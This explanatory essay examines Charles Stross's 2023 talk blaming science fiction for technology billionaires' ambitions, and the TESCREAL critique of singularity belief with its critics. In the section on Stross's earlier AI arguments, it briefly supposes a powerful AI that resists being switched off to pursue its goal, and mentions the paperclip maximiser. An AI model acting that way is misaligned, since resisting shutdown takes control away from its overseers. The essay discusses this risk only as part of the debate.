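# Charles Stross's "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus" and the critique of singularity narratives

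## The talk, its author and its argument

The Torment Nexus is a joke about technology companies and science fiction. Alex Blechman, a game designer and writer for the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, posted it on Twitter on 8 November 2021. Facebook had just renamed itself Meta and announced plans to build a "metaverse", a word from Neal Stephenson's dystopian novel *Snow Crash* (1992). In the joke, a novelist explains that the Torment Nexus in the book was a cautionary tale. A technology company then announces that it has at long last created the Torment Nexus, "from classic sci-fi novel Don't Create The Torment Nexus". Blechman did not say what the Torment Nexus does. People now use the name for any real product that copies a fictional invention despite the story's warning against it.

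Two years later, the British science fiction writer Charles Stross built a talk around the joke. In "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus", he argued that a few technology billionaires had taken the science fiction of their youth as a plan for the real world, that it was never fit for this use, and that everybody else has to live with the results. The ambitions he attacked include space colonies, immortality and machines more intelligent than people.

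A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all mental abilities. The singularity is a supposed point at which machines smarter than humans make technological change too fast to foresee or control. The usual account of how this would happen is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" this sense, most influentially in a 1993 essay in which he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He also used the idea in his novels.

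### Stross and *Accelerando*

Stross has first-hand experience of both the technology industry and science fiction. *Charles Stross*, the biographical note on his publisher Tor's website, lists jobs as a technical writer, programmer, journalist and pharmacist, and degrees in pharmacy and computer science. His first professional story appeared in 1987, but SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles* dates his prominence to the late 1990s, when he began to publish fiction more regularly. He was also writing code for a start-up then, during the first dot-com boom. According to Singularity Weblog, which interviewed him, that job led to the short story "Lobsters", which grew into *Accelerando* (2005).

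*Accelerando* is among the fullest fictional treatments of a singularity. Its nine chapters each cover roughly a decade of the twenty-first century and follow the Macx family and their AI cat, Aineko. The early chapters are set in a recognisable world with faster computers and instant access to information. By the end, superhuman intelligences have taken apart most of the solar system and rebuilt it as "computronium", matter arranged to do nothing but compute, and the outlook for people is grim. A reader who wanted to hasten this future would be acting much like the company in Blechman's joke.

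In 2012 Stross and Cory Doctorow published a comic novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*. In an online discussion of it, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, Stross (2012) placed the two of them with Vinge and Stephenson in a small group of writers whose main audience was computing people. He suggested that these readers want stories in which "things get smarter", while traditional science fiction readers want stories in which "things go faster". Some of the people he later accused of misreading the genre were therefore his own readers. This gives some weight to the "heartfelt apology for my part in the silicon valley oligarchy's rise to power" in his 2023 talk, a line that Werdmuller (2023) highlighted in *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus*.

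### From Stuttgart to *Scientific American*

Stross gave the talk in Stuttgart in the second week of November 2023, at an event that *Cuttings* (2024) identifies as the Next Frontiers Applied Fiction Day. He had put the text on his blog by Friday 10 November, according to a post from that day, *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023). University of Stuttgart's *Next Frontiers* (2026) describes the event series as a meeting of researchers, storytellers, artists and entrepreneurs who explore visions of a good future. Stross warned his audience to be very careful about applying fiction. He promised to skip "the usual cheerleader talk" and to explain why he and his colleagues are "terrible guides to the future".

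Scientific American published a shorter version in December as *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction They…* (2023). Blechman's joke opens the blog text but comes at the end of the magazine version. The magazine version also omits the blog text's attack on a government summit on AI safety, so readers who know only that version will take the essay for a complaint about rockets and virtual reality and miss its criticism of AI policy.

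Stross (2017) had already made part of this argument in the abstract for a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a German hackers' conference. He wrote that science fiction authors have "expectations and political assumptions" that draw them to "the shiny surface of new technologies" and away from how people will use them. He was then asking why writers get the future wrong, but by 2023 he was worried about readers with enough money to act on those mistakes.

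### The argument, step by step

Put in order, the case runs as follows.

1. A handful of billionaires are spending their fortunes on projects that resemble the science fiction they read when young.
2. Science fiction writers are "popular entertainers" who rework older stories for a living, so their work is no forecast.
3. The stories they rework carry political assumptions that go back to two American magazine editors, Hugo Gernsback and John W. Campbell.
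4. The billionaires took in those assumptions uncritically, and took warnings for plans.
5. Their wealth now imposes the result on everyone, through public policy as well as through products.

The list of projects comes from the Scientific American version. Elon Musk wants to colonise Mars. Jeff Bezos prefers giant habitats in orbit, based on plans from the 1970s. Peter Thiel funds research into AI, life extension and "seasteading", or building floating settlements at sea. Mark Zuckerberg has spent ten billion dollars on the metaverse, and the investor Marc Andreessen has published a "techno-optimist manifesto" in favour of unregulated technological capitalism. Stross puts their combined wealth at more than half a trillion dollars. He also gives some signs of what they read. Thiel co-founded Palantir, whose name comes from *The Lord of the Rings*, and told the *Atlantic* that he wanted to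 be immortal like Tolkien's elves. Musk lands rockets on barges with names from Iain M. Banks's novels.

The examples on the list are not equally strong evidence. The metaverse is the clearest, since the word and much of the idea come from a single novel. The physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed the orbital habitats of the 1970s as engineering projects. Andreessen's manifesto is a political tract, and an investor's dislike of regulation can be explained without science fiction. Resemblance is also weak evidence of influence, because science fiction has described almost every machine that anyone could want, so nearly any ambitious project will resemble some story.

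The talk's argument depends most on the claim about entertainers, which Stross explains with a comparison from his old trade. A large language model learns to continue a passage in a likely way by training on an enormous body of text. If much of that text came from earlier models, the new model also learns their habits and errors, and after several rounds the rarer material tends to disappear and the output becomes more typical. Stross thinks science fiction works in much the same way. Writers grow up on older science fiction, and to make a living they must please an audience whose expectations were formed by the same books. Hence most science fiction is, in his phrase, "small-c conservative", and any foresight in it "strictly coincidental". The genre, he says, does not develop by the scientific method. A novelist's bad idea about life on Mars can go on selling for eighty years because it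 faces no outside check like the laboratory tests that usually rule out a physicist's bad ideas.

Stross repeats this view in Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (2025), saying that writers are not "in the business of predicting the future" and only sometimes get it right by accident. Yet his answers also weaken the comparison. He gathers material from general reading and a scrapbook of scientific papers, and he stopped reading other people's science fiction about a decade ago, so the genre can hardly be his main training material. He is also visibly pleased with *Rule 34*, a police novel set in 2022 in which AI without consciousness takes an alarming part in human relationships, and calls it "a very near-miss at predicting our LLM-riddled present". This step in his argument still holds, because it doesn't require correct predictions to be "strictly coincidental",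 only that nobody can tell beforehand which stories will turn out right.

### Gernsback, Campbell and their readers

Gernsback, an inventor and publisher, started *Modern Electrics*, a magazine about electronics and radio, in 1908. In 1926 he founded *Amazing Stories* to publish stories about a technological future. In the Scientific American version, Stross describes the Gernsback strain of science fiction as a mixture of the American dream of getting rich, an uncritical faith in technological solutions and "a side order of frontier colonialism". He likens it to Italian futurism, the early twentieth-century art movement that despised the past and celebrated speed, machinery, violence and youth, and he considers both "wide open to far-right thought". Campbell, Gernsback's rival, edited *Astounding Science Fiction* from 1937 until 1971 and promoted Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov. Stross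 calls him a racist, a sexist and a red-baiter. Stross adds to these two men the novelist Ayn Rand, whose philosophy accepted no social system except laissez-faire capitalism. He also adds Russian cosmism, a mystical tradition of space travel and resurrection, and a current of eugenics that he finds throughout the genre until the 1980s.

The field has come to largely share Stross's opinion of Campbell, and in 2019 the magazine Campbell had edited took his name off its award for new writers. It is less clear whether Campbell's politics reached the people Stross has in mind. Most of the books that Stross connects with particular billionaires fall outside Campbell's tradition. *Snow Crash* satirises a privatised America, Banks's novels depict what Stross himself calls "a galactic socialist utopia", and Tolkien was an Oxford philologist writing fantasy. If Campbell's assumptions reached Musk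 or Thiel, they must have done so through the genre at large, and Stross names no story that conveyed them. In the Science Fiction Book Club interview, he also says that Banks and Bruce Sterling completely revolutionised space opera in the 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the genre mostly repeats its predecessors.

Stross makes two accusations about how the men he criticizes read science fiction, and he does not keep them apart. In an extract from the blog text in the weblog post *…ever wonder why the 21st century feels like we're living in a…*, he says the ideology called TESCREAL comes from "an uncritical reading of the bad science fiction of decades past". Its critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres use that acronym for seven overlapping beliefs about humanity's technological future. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, Stross says the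 men read cyberpunk, the 1980s fiction of computer networks and corporate rule, and "mistook a dystopia for a road map".

Those are different mistakes. Someone who builds the nightmare city of a cyberpunk novel has missed the author's deliberate warning. A reader who wants to go to Mars after finishing an old magazine story has understood it, because the author wanted to go too, but Stross objects to the politics that came with the story. Blechman's joke covers only the first of these readers. The apology makes more sense for the second, since a writer has little reason to be sorry that others ignored a warning and more reason to be sorry for making conquest look like fun.

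The last step of the argument concerns power. The Canadian novelist Karl Schroeder told Stross that "every technology comes with an implied political agenda", and Stross infers that whoever pays for the technology chooses the agenda for the rest of us. In the blog text, as quoted in *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future*, he complains that rich men pour medical resources into their own immortality instead of funding a broad vaccine that would prevent COVID-19 infection altogether, while public infrastructure rots and social networks spread hatred to sell advertising. This part of the argument hardly depends on science fiction, because the complaint that so few people decide so much would be just as strong if the same men had taken their ideas from economics textbooks.

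### Bletchley Park

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the site of Britain's wartime codebreaking, on 1 and 2 November 2023, days before Stross spoke in Stuttgart. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration, which called for international cooperation on the risks of AI. The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, attended, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed Musk on stage in London on the evening the summit closed.

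Stross saw the sales talk of AI companies colliding there with the "obsession" of the Rationalists, an online community devoted to clear reasoning, many of whose members fear that a superintelligence could destroy humanity. He says "I think this is bullshit", and in the passage that *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* reproduces, he says the whole "panicky agenda" seems to have come out of stories by "popular entertainers like me, writers trying to earn a living".

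He gives two kinds of reasons. The first is that very rich people are influencing the investment markets with "shadow puppets" made out of fiction they half remember from their teens. The second is that these people are unintentionally steering state policy on privacy, data mining, face recognition and language models, based on ideas about the organisation of society that he calls "frankly misguided and crankish". He thinks a story about imaginary technology is distorting policy on existing technology.

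The charge about money fits poorly with the rest of the talk. It implies that the billionaires know the story they are promoting is false, but elsewhere Stross describes them as true believers who mistake fiction for a plan. Both may be true, of different people or of the same person at different times. But the two claims require different evidence, and a believer is likely to keep spending after the markets have lost interest.

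His picture of the summit is also too narrow. The declaration warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models, but it also listed bias, fairness and privacy, which are close to the subjects Stross thought the story was distorting. The summit commissioned a scientific report under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning whose concern about AI is hard to attribute to an interest in rockets or a company's share price. Stross also offers no argument about AI itself in this passage. He rejects the agenda because of where he thinks it came from and who stands to gain, and does not discuss whether systems more capable than people could escape human control or how soon anyone might build them.

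### History, cause and value

Some of the five steps are historical claims that people can check against records. Company accounts and interviews show what Musk, Bezos, Thiel and Zuckerberg pay for. Back issues and letters show what Gernsback and Campbell printed and believed. The claim that writers recycle older stories is also literary history, but "no forecast" adds a claim about reliability. Somebody could test that by checking a fair sample of old stories against what happened.

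Stross claims that science fiction influenced the billionaires' projects and that the billionaires' beliefs influenced the agenda at Bletchley. Both are causal claims, and resemblance and borrowed names are weak evidence for them. Stross would have to show that these men would have acted differently if they had read other books, and that governments would have worried about other things if the men had kept quiet. The economics writer Noah Smith, among others, has objected to the causal argument.

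Stross's remaining claims are value judgments. He holds that the politics of the old magazines are dangerous, that a vaccine is a better use of money than a search for immortality, and that nobody should be rich enough to choose a future for eight billion people. He states these claims the most passionately and argues for them the least, perhaps because he expected a Stuttgart audience to share them. They do not depend on his causal account of science fiction's influence. Someone who thinks *Snow Crash* had no influence on Zuckerberg can still believe that ten billion dollars should have gone elsewhere, and an admirer of the Mars programme can accept everything Stross says about Campbell without wanting the programme stopped.

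## Singularity belief as a religion: the TESCREAL critique and its critics

Gebru and Torres treat the seven parts of TESCREAL as one bundle. Gebru is a computer scientist who works on bias in AI and founded the research institute DAIR. Torres is a philosopher and historian who spent years as a longtermist before turning against longtermism. In 2023 they were writing a paper about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation from that summer, Torres says that the same people kept turning up under several headings and that listing all their affiliations had made the draft unmanageable, so they used the acronym to shorten it.

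- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to radically enhance their bodies and minds.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, a libertarian one that formed around Max More's Extropy Institute.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that self-improving AI will bring about the singularity.
- Cosmism, in the modern form that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave it, holds that our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe itself.
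- Rationalism is a community, founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve human reasoning.
- Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good with limited resources.
- Longtermism is the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

The list mixes doctrines with communities. A person can accept or reject longtermism, but rationalism and effective altruism are also groups of people, who have their own websites and conferences and disagree about plenty among themselves.

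### The case for one bundle

Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL bundle" in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They begin with the bundle's roots in eugenics, which they divide into two waves, according to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The first wave began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to improve the "human stock" over many generations by controlling who had children. The second emerged in the 1990s, when biotechnology made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. Transhumanism links the two waves. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, according to a digest of the paper by the non-profit Globaia.

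That establishes transhumanism's ancestry fairly well, but it shows much less about effective altruism, which began with global poverty and took its method from moral philosophy and charity evaluation. Gebru partly concedes this in the Truthdig conversation. She says that "the real part", the last four letters of the acronym, "does not have to be transhumanist", although she thinks all seven ideologies share a utilitarian habit of maximising something.

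Gebru and Torres have more direct evidence about attitudes. They report messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence, and they object that prominent TESCREAL adherents cite Charles Murray, whose writing on race and IQ they consider racist. They also describe a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested, in which a candidate with an IQ of 100 would have lost points. These examples are damning for the people involved, but they don't show that anyone who accepts longtermism must share their opinion of IQ.

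The second part of the case is about people and money. Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the standard example. He took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s and helped to found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru justifies using one acronym by saying, "They all go to the same conferences." The paper's list of wealthy sympathisers includes Musk, Thiel, Andreessen, Bankman-Fried and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Gebru and Torres say that the billionaires on the list have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. But Tallinn has funded research on the dangers of AI, while Andreessen campaigns against people who want to slow it down, so a total that includes both men is a better measure of the wealth around the subject than of support for any one goal.

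The third part is the shared utopia. Gebru and Torres attribute the same story to the whole bundle: AGI that does what we want will cure ageing, settle space and make everyone rich, and AGI that goes wrong will kill everyone. They call these "two sides of the same coin", because either way building AGI becomes the most important thing anyone can do. Gebru illustrates this with the history of the leading AI companies. Musk and Thiel funded DeepMind, whose aim was AGI. After Google bought it, Musk and others became afraid and founded OpenAI to build AGI for everyone's benefit. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic, with hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, most of it from the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, who later went to prison for fraud. This history is the critique's best evidence, because it shows how fear of AGI in the wrong hands led people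 to found two more companies to build it, and it doesn't depend on the link to Galton. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, takes up the same point, and the linguist Emily Bender has used the acronym to criticise AI 2027, a written scenario of the AI future.

The paper's engineering argument also doesn't depend on its claims about eugenics. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres write that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system built for a specific application, but that an undefined system "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They conclude that researchers should build systems with a defined purpose.

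### What Stross took and what he added

Stross took the seven-part TESCREAL list from Gebru and Torres, who trace its ideologies to eugenics by way of transhumanism. He traces them to old science fiction, as his talk's remark about an "uncritical reading" of the genre shows.

He also says that the bundle is a religion, because it promises humanity a destiny among the stars. Some months before he spoke in Stuttgart, Gebru had called it "basically a secular religion" in the Truthdig conversation. She argued that it is useful to the rich, because a billionaire who is told he must save humanity from extinction does not have to give up his fortune, or worry much about racial discrimination in his factory. Stross is more interested in where the beliefs came from. In a 2025 interview with the news agency AFP, he said that TESCREAL is what happens when "relatively bright, technologically-interested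 former Christians" set out to "reinvent religion". He called Christianity a template for religions that take ideas from many sources and "glom them together", and said that TESCREAL does the same with ideas about technology.

Stross has first-hand knowledge of some of this. He told AFP that *Accelerando* was partly inspired by the Extropians' mailing list, where "some interesting and very odd people" discussed self-improving AI, cryonics and space colonies. He believes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil "strip-mined" those discussions for his books predicting the singularity. His account supports Gebru and Torres's claim of a shared community, but it complicates his own history of the ideas, because here they passed from the believers into his novel. He is now writing a story in which humanity's distant descendants fight holy wars over who will set the rules in an AI heaven that nobody has built.

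Stross and the people he criticises disagree most about longtermism. In the 2023 talk he defined it as the belief that we should discount harm to people alive today, such as the harm from climate change, if doing so brings us closer to colonising the universe. William MacAskill, one of its founders, has defined it as the view that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time" (quoted in *The History of AI Rights Research*, 2022), which is broad enough that almost anyone who worries about nuclear waste could accept it.

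Stross's version is a caricature of a stronger doctrine that some longtermists hold. Torres explains the reasoning with an estimate that 10⁵⁸ people could live in the reachable universe. If a project lowered the risk of extinction by just one part in a billion billion (10⁻¹⁸), it would save 10⁴⁰ expected lives, while only about 8 × 10⁹ people are alive today. By this arithmetic, almost no present benefit can compete. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill drew a similar conclusion in 2019, writing that when we weigh our options we may "simply ignore" the effects of the first hundred or even thousand years. Stross is right that the doctrine can justify neglecting people alive today, but he is wrong to include that neglect in his definition of longtermism, since a person can give future people great weight without accepting this calculation.

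Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, adds in the magazine essay *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people. Brennan also argues that caring about the far future should make climate change more urgent. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand, and Brennan reckons that a longtermist who took only that risk seriously would have to consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they think AI and engineered pandemics are more dangerous, and whether they are right is mostly a factual question.

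### Earlier arguments about AI

Stross had argued about the facts before, in a June 2011 blog post called "Three arguments against the singularity". He wrote it partly to correct readers of *Accelerando* who took him for a "fire-breathing extropian zealot", a phrase of his that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Stross on Singularity*. The blog post *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?* (2011) sets out the three arguments, which concern human-level AI, uploading minds into computers, and the idea that we already live in a simulation.

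The first matters most here. Stross thinks people will want machines that attend to human needs and will have little use for machines with their own desires. Such an AI would treat its owner's needs as its own. In a passage that *Three arguments against the singularity* reproduces, he says it would be no more likely to turn on its owner than we are "to shoot ourselves in the head", and no more likely to try to raise its own intelligence than a right hand is to grow a motorcycle. He therefore expected no hard take-off, no slow take-off, and no "AI-mediated exponential outburst" of any kind, only "increasingly solicitous machines" around us, as Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quotes him. He was more cautious in his claims about uploading. He saw no obvious reason why it should be impossible, and predicted fierce theological quarrels if it became practical.

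The argument about motives assumes that designers will succeed in giving an AI the motives they intend, and the usual worry about AI is that they won't. Brennan argues that people can switch off an ordinary program that malfunctions, but a powerful AI with the wrong goal would have a reason to stop them. It would not need a sense of self, only a goal and enough understanding to recognize that it can't reach the goal if it is switched off.

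Stross came close to saying this himself in his December 2017 keynote at the Chaos Communication Congress in Leipzig, which prompted an interview in The Parallax, *This is not the future sci-fi writer Charlie Stross predicted*. He proposed that corporations are already a kind of old, very slow AI. A company pursues its goals, mainly profit, through employees who can each leave without changing those goals. He compared this with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because somebody told it to make them. People can therefore learn how a powerful artificial agent behaves by studying what companies have done to the climate, to their regulators and to people's attention.

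Stross's analogy between corporations and slow AIs is a good one, and it weakens his 2011 position. A corporation has no inner self that competes with ours, yet Stross says it can do enormous harm while legislators fail to restrain it. If slow AIs made of people and paperwork are that hard to restrain, a fast one should be harder. The analogy is also hard to reconcile with his dismissal of the AI safety agenda at Bletchley Park six years after he drew it. He could answer that fast AI is nowhere near, but that is a forecast, which would have to be settled by evidence about AI.

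### One label for people who disagree

Brennan mainly objects that TESCREAL groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky believes that AGI built with present knowledge would wipe out humanity, and he wants to stop AI research indefinitely. Andreessen believes that anyone who delays AI is responsible for deaths. Brennan admits that the two share assumptions that would startle an outsider: that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats would look just as similar to a medieval peasant, because both believe in elections. So the term can help explain Silicon Valley to outsiders. But Brennan objects that Torres attributes the premises of a conversation to everyone who takes part in it, when many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

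Torres knew about the quarrel between AI's "boosters and doomers". In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an introduction to the term TESCREAL published in Truthdig, Torres presents the bundle as the common origin of both camps. In the conversation with Gebru, Torres says the two camps imagine much the same future and differ over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Gebru and Torres also acknowledge in their 2024 paper that many people working on AGI don't hold these views.

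That answers the charge of carelessness better than the charge of uselessness. A difference over probability determines whether a person wants to ban a technology or subsidise it, and governments have to choose between the two. A minister who knows that somebody is a "TESCREAList" still can't tell which one they will ask for.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object to the TESCREAL critique from the left. Hughes has a stake in the debate, since he directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and has long argued for a left-wing transhumanism. In a 2023 essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they accused Gebru and Torres of linking elites, institutions and unpopular ideas as conspiracy theorists do. They were still disputing the acronym in 2025 on a podcast, Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times*.

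The word "conspiracy" is too strong, because Gebru and Torres base their case on mailing lists, shared offices, published books and donations, and it doesn't require a secret plan. Apart from cosmism, the overlaps are easy to find. Yudkowsky was an Extropian in the 1990s, then founded an institute named after the singularity and later the website where the rationalists gathered. Hughes and Sennesh are more persuasive when they say that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. Gebru and Torres found a libertarian, IQ-minded bundle partly because they started from Bostrom and the people around him. If they had started from Hughes, they would have found many of the same hopes for technology alongside quite different politics.

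### Where cosmism came from

Cosmism is the weakest part of the acronym. Brennan calls it a near-synonym for extropianism and points out that without it the remaining letters can be rearranged to spell REALEST. Cosmism matters to Stross's argument, however, because he holds that Russian cosmism helped form the American transhumanism of the 1990s and brought Christian ideas of resurrection into it. Critics reply that cosmism and transhumanism arose in parallel and that nobody has shown a connection.

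The dates support the critics. Nikolai Fyodorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's common task was to raise the dead by scientific means and settle other worlds to make room for them. The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky read as a teenager in the library where Fyodorov worked, so cosmism has at least a personal link to spaceflight. But More and a colleague founded the Extropy Institute in 1988, and a book-length selection of Fyodorov's writings did not appear in English until 1990. English-speaking transhumanists also had predecessors who wrote in English. In 1929 the British scientist J. D. Bernal wrote about habitats in space and people rebuilt as machines. Goertzel did adopt the Russian name in *A Cosmist Manifesto*, but he published it in 2010, much too late to influence the transhumanists of the 1990s.

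This dispute mostly doesn't affect Gebru and Torres, since Torres said in 2023 that they were "really focused on the modern form". Torres has since gone further, writing in the reference entry *TESCREAL* that the movement has roots in "19th-century Russian Cosmism". Fyodorov's ideas could have reached the Extropians indirectly, through Tsiolkovsky and popular writing about space, but nobody has traced that route. Stross has identified a striking resemblance between Fyodorov and the Extropians, but has no evidence that the Extropians had read him.

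### What the religion comparison would show

The comparison of singularity belief to religion predates the acronym TESCREAL and has persisted through several changes in the technology. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council draws on 2008 work by the religion scholar Robert Geraci to argue that in stories about AI, as in many Jewish and Christian ones, a time of upheaval must come before the new Eden. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein describes a literal case in which Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". In *The Washington Post*, Shullenberger (2026) recalls that Yudkowsky, as a teenager, called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life".

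Some of the parallels are loose. In the Christian story the catastrophe leads to salvation and the faithful survive it, whereas in Yudkowsky's everyone dies. People also commonly predict both paradise and ruin when a technology is powerful enough. In the 1950s they expected nuclear physics to bring nearly free electricity or the end of civilisation, and the fear was based on real bombs. Stross's label "former Christians" doesn't fit the leading figures very well, since Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and Kurzweil's parents were secular Jews who raised him as a Unitarian. Stross can argue that Christianity shaped the whole culture, but that influence would extend to the sceptics as well.

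If the comparison with religion held, it would help explain why people devote their lives to the subject and why some stay after a predicted date has passed. It might also be a warning. Torres left longtermism partly after reading about utopian movements that turned violent, and came to fear any creed that combines a perfect future with the view that ends justify means. That fear is reasonable for a movement with money and political access. Brennan answers that Torres has found effective altruists raising funds, advising governments and courting journalists, as every movement does. Brennan adds that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. The warning would be stronger with examples of TESCREAL adherents doing something that an ordinary pressure group would not.

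Comparing these beliefs to a religion can't show that they are false. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), some researchers in AI ethics argue that the influence of these ideologies undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. The moral criticism may be fair, if the movement's attitudes have distorted whose safety it cares about. The intellectual criticism commits the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a claim is true by its origin instead of the evidence for it. Kahn (2026) makes a similar mistake in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*. He quotes Musk's prediction that "Money won't matter in 2036" and concludes that it is a vision of the lion lying down with the lamb, not an economic forecast. It may well be both. The prediction is probably wrong, but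 people will be able to check it in 2036.

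## Did science fiction shape what technology billionaires build?

Most of the argument over Stross's talk has been about cause and effect. His critics and allies offer three explanations for why the billionaires' projects look like old science fiction, and they often switch between them.

Science fiction could be connected to what technology billionaires build in three ways. Readers may misread the stories and miss the warning, as in Blechman's joke. They may also understand the stories well enough and absorb their politics, such as the belief that engineers should run things or that space is a frontier to conquer. Or the books may change very little, because people who already want rockets or lower taxes choose books that suit them and later quote those books to make their plans sound grander.

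Stross told Nautilus, which interviewed six science fiction authors, that he regrets not stressing in *Accelerando* how terrible the singularity is for humanity. A blunter ending might help readers who would otherwise miss the warning, but it wouldn't affect those who want encouragement, because they can find it in another book.

### Noah Smith's reply

Noah Smith, who writes the economics newsletter Noahpinion, published the fullest reply to Stross, *In defense of science fiction*. He grants that people misread warnings. After Michael Lewis wrote *Liar's Poker*, a memoir of the excesses of bond trading in the 1980s, fans deluged him with questions about how to get into the business. But Smith finds that hardly any of the projects listed in Stross's Scientific American article come from fiction meant as a warning.

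Smith associates Mars colonies and orbital habitats with hopeful fiction, such as Banks's Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy. He says fiction generally presents longer lives and virtual worlds as good things with some drawbacks. AI appears as a monster in *The Terminator*, but also as R2-D2, WALL-E and Data from *Star Trek*, and the rich people who fund AI say they want the friendly kind. On this subject, at least, they seem to have understood the warnings. The remaining example is seasteading, which Stephenson mocks in *Snow Crash*, but it doesn't worry Smith.

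Smith is right about most of the list, but he passes too quickly over the metaverse. Stross had named *Snow Crash* as its source, and Smith answers with a remark about virtual reality in general, although some of the best-known stories about virtual worlds, from *Neuromancer* to *The Matrix*, are bleak. *Snow Crash* is still an awkward example for Stross, because most of the horror in it happens outside the Metaverse. The federal government has fallen apart, corporate franchises run daily life, and the hero delivers pizza for the Mafia. Ali Rıza Taşkale, in Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026), calls Stephenson's Metaverse a "consolation prize" for people in a collapsed society. A reader who wants to build it may have missed why the characters need consoling, but he has picked one of the few pleasant things in the book.

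Smith also objects that Stross makes two "almost diametrically opposite" charges: that billionaires misread science fiction's warnings and that they absorbed its politics. Readers who took their politics from Gernsback and Campbell understood them perfectly. Smith doubts that the stories gave billionaires their beliefs, because science fiction is so varied that anyone who reads it widely will meet Ursula K. Le Guin as well as Robert Heinlein. If billionaires come away believing that billionaires are good, he writes, "it's probably what they went in wanting to hear".

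He calls this an impulse and admits that it would be very hard to test. Researchers might compare places before and after a censorship code changed what people could read, but censors respond to a society's values, so the code and a later change in values might have the same cause. Smith doesn't think fiction is powerless. He cites *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and suggests that climate fiction may have inspired the engineers who improved solar panels and batteries. If so, science fiction can also be blamed for other technologies, though the evidence for both claims is equally thin.

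### Different books, different readings

Stross can answer the charge of contradiction, since someone could misread *Snow Crash* and still understand a story from Campbell's magazine. He also told Nautilus that billionaires are "not critical readers". He said they missed the subtext of what they read as children and failed to notice where there was "a worrying absence of subtext". This one fault could explain why they would both miss Stephenson's satire and accept Campbell's politics uncritically.

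This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain why, by Stross's account, readers absorbed only the politics that suit a rich man. If careless readers absorb politics without noticing, they should also have absorbed Stephenson's contempt for corporate rule and Banks's socialism. The most likely explanation is Smith's, that readers took from the books what they already wanted. Stross comes partway to this view when he tells Nautilus that Silicon Valley now attracts people who already share its outlook.

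In the same set of interviews, the novelist N. K. Jemisin goes further and doubts that science fiction influenced these men at all. She thinks they claim it did because "it makes them seem smart". She says people shouldn't accept "a book made me do it" from a billionaire, since they wouldn't accept it from a three-year-old.

Cory Doctorow has the best evidence that readers simply misread science fiction. He wrote his first novel to show how horrific an economy based on reputation would be, and many readers have sent him excited emails saying they were going to build the technology in it. Doctorow also thinks Jeff Bezos's first positive review on Amazon was for that novel. The novel came out in 2003, when Amazon had been publishing customers' ratings for years, so if Doctorow remembers correctly, Bezos was praising a book about something he had already partly built.

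### A socialist's utopia

Technology leaders praise Iain M. Banks, a Scottish socialist who died in 2013, more often than any other science fiction author. His Culture novels describe a civilisation without money or want, in which superintelligent AIs called Minds run nearly everything. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) gives several examples of this praise. Jeff Bezos has called Banks "a huge personal favourite". Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his book club in 2015. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy". The paper also lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, but for him it cites only commentators who connect his company with the Culture.

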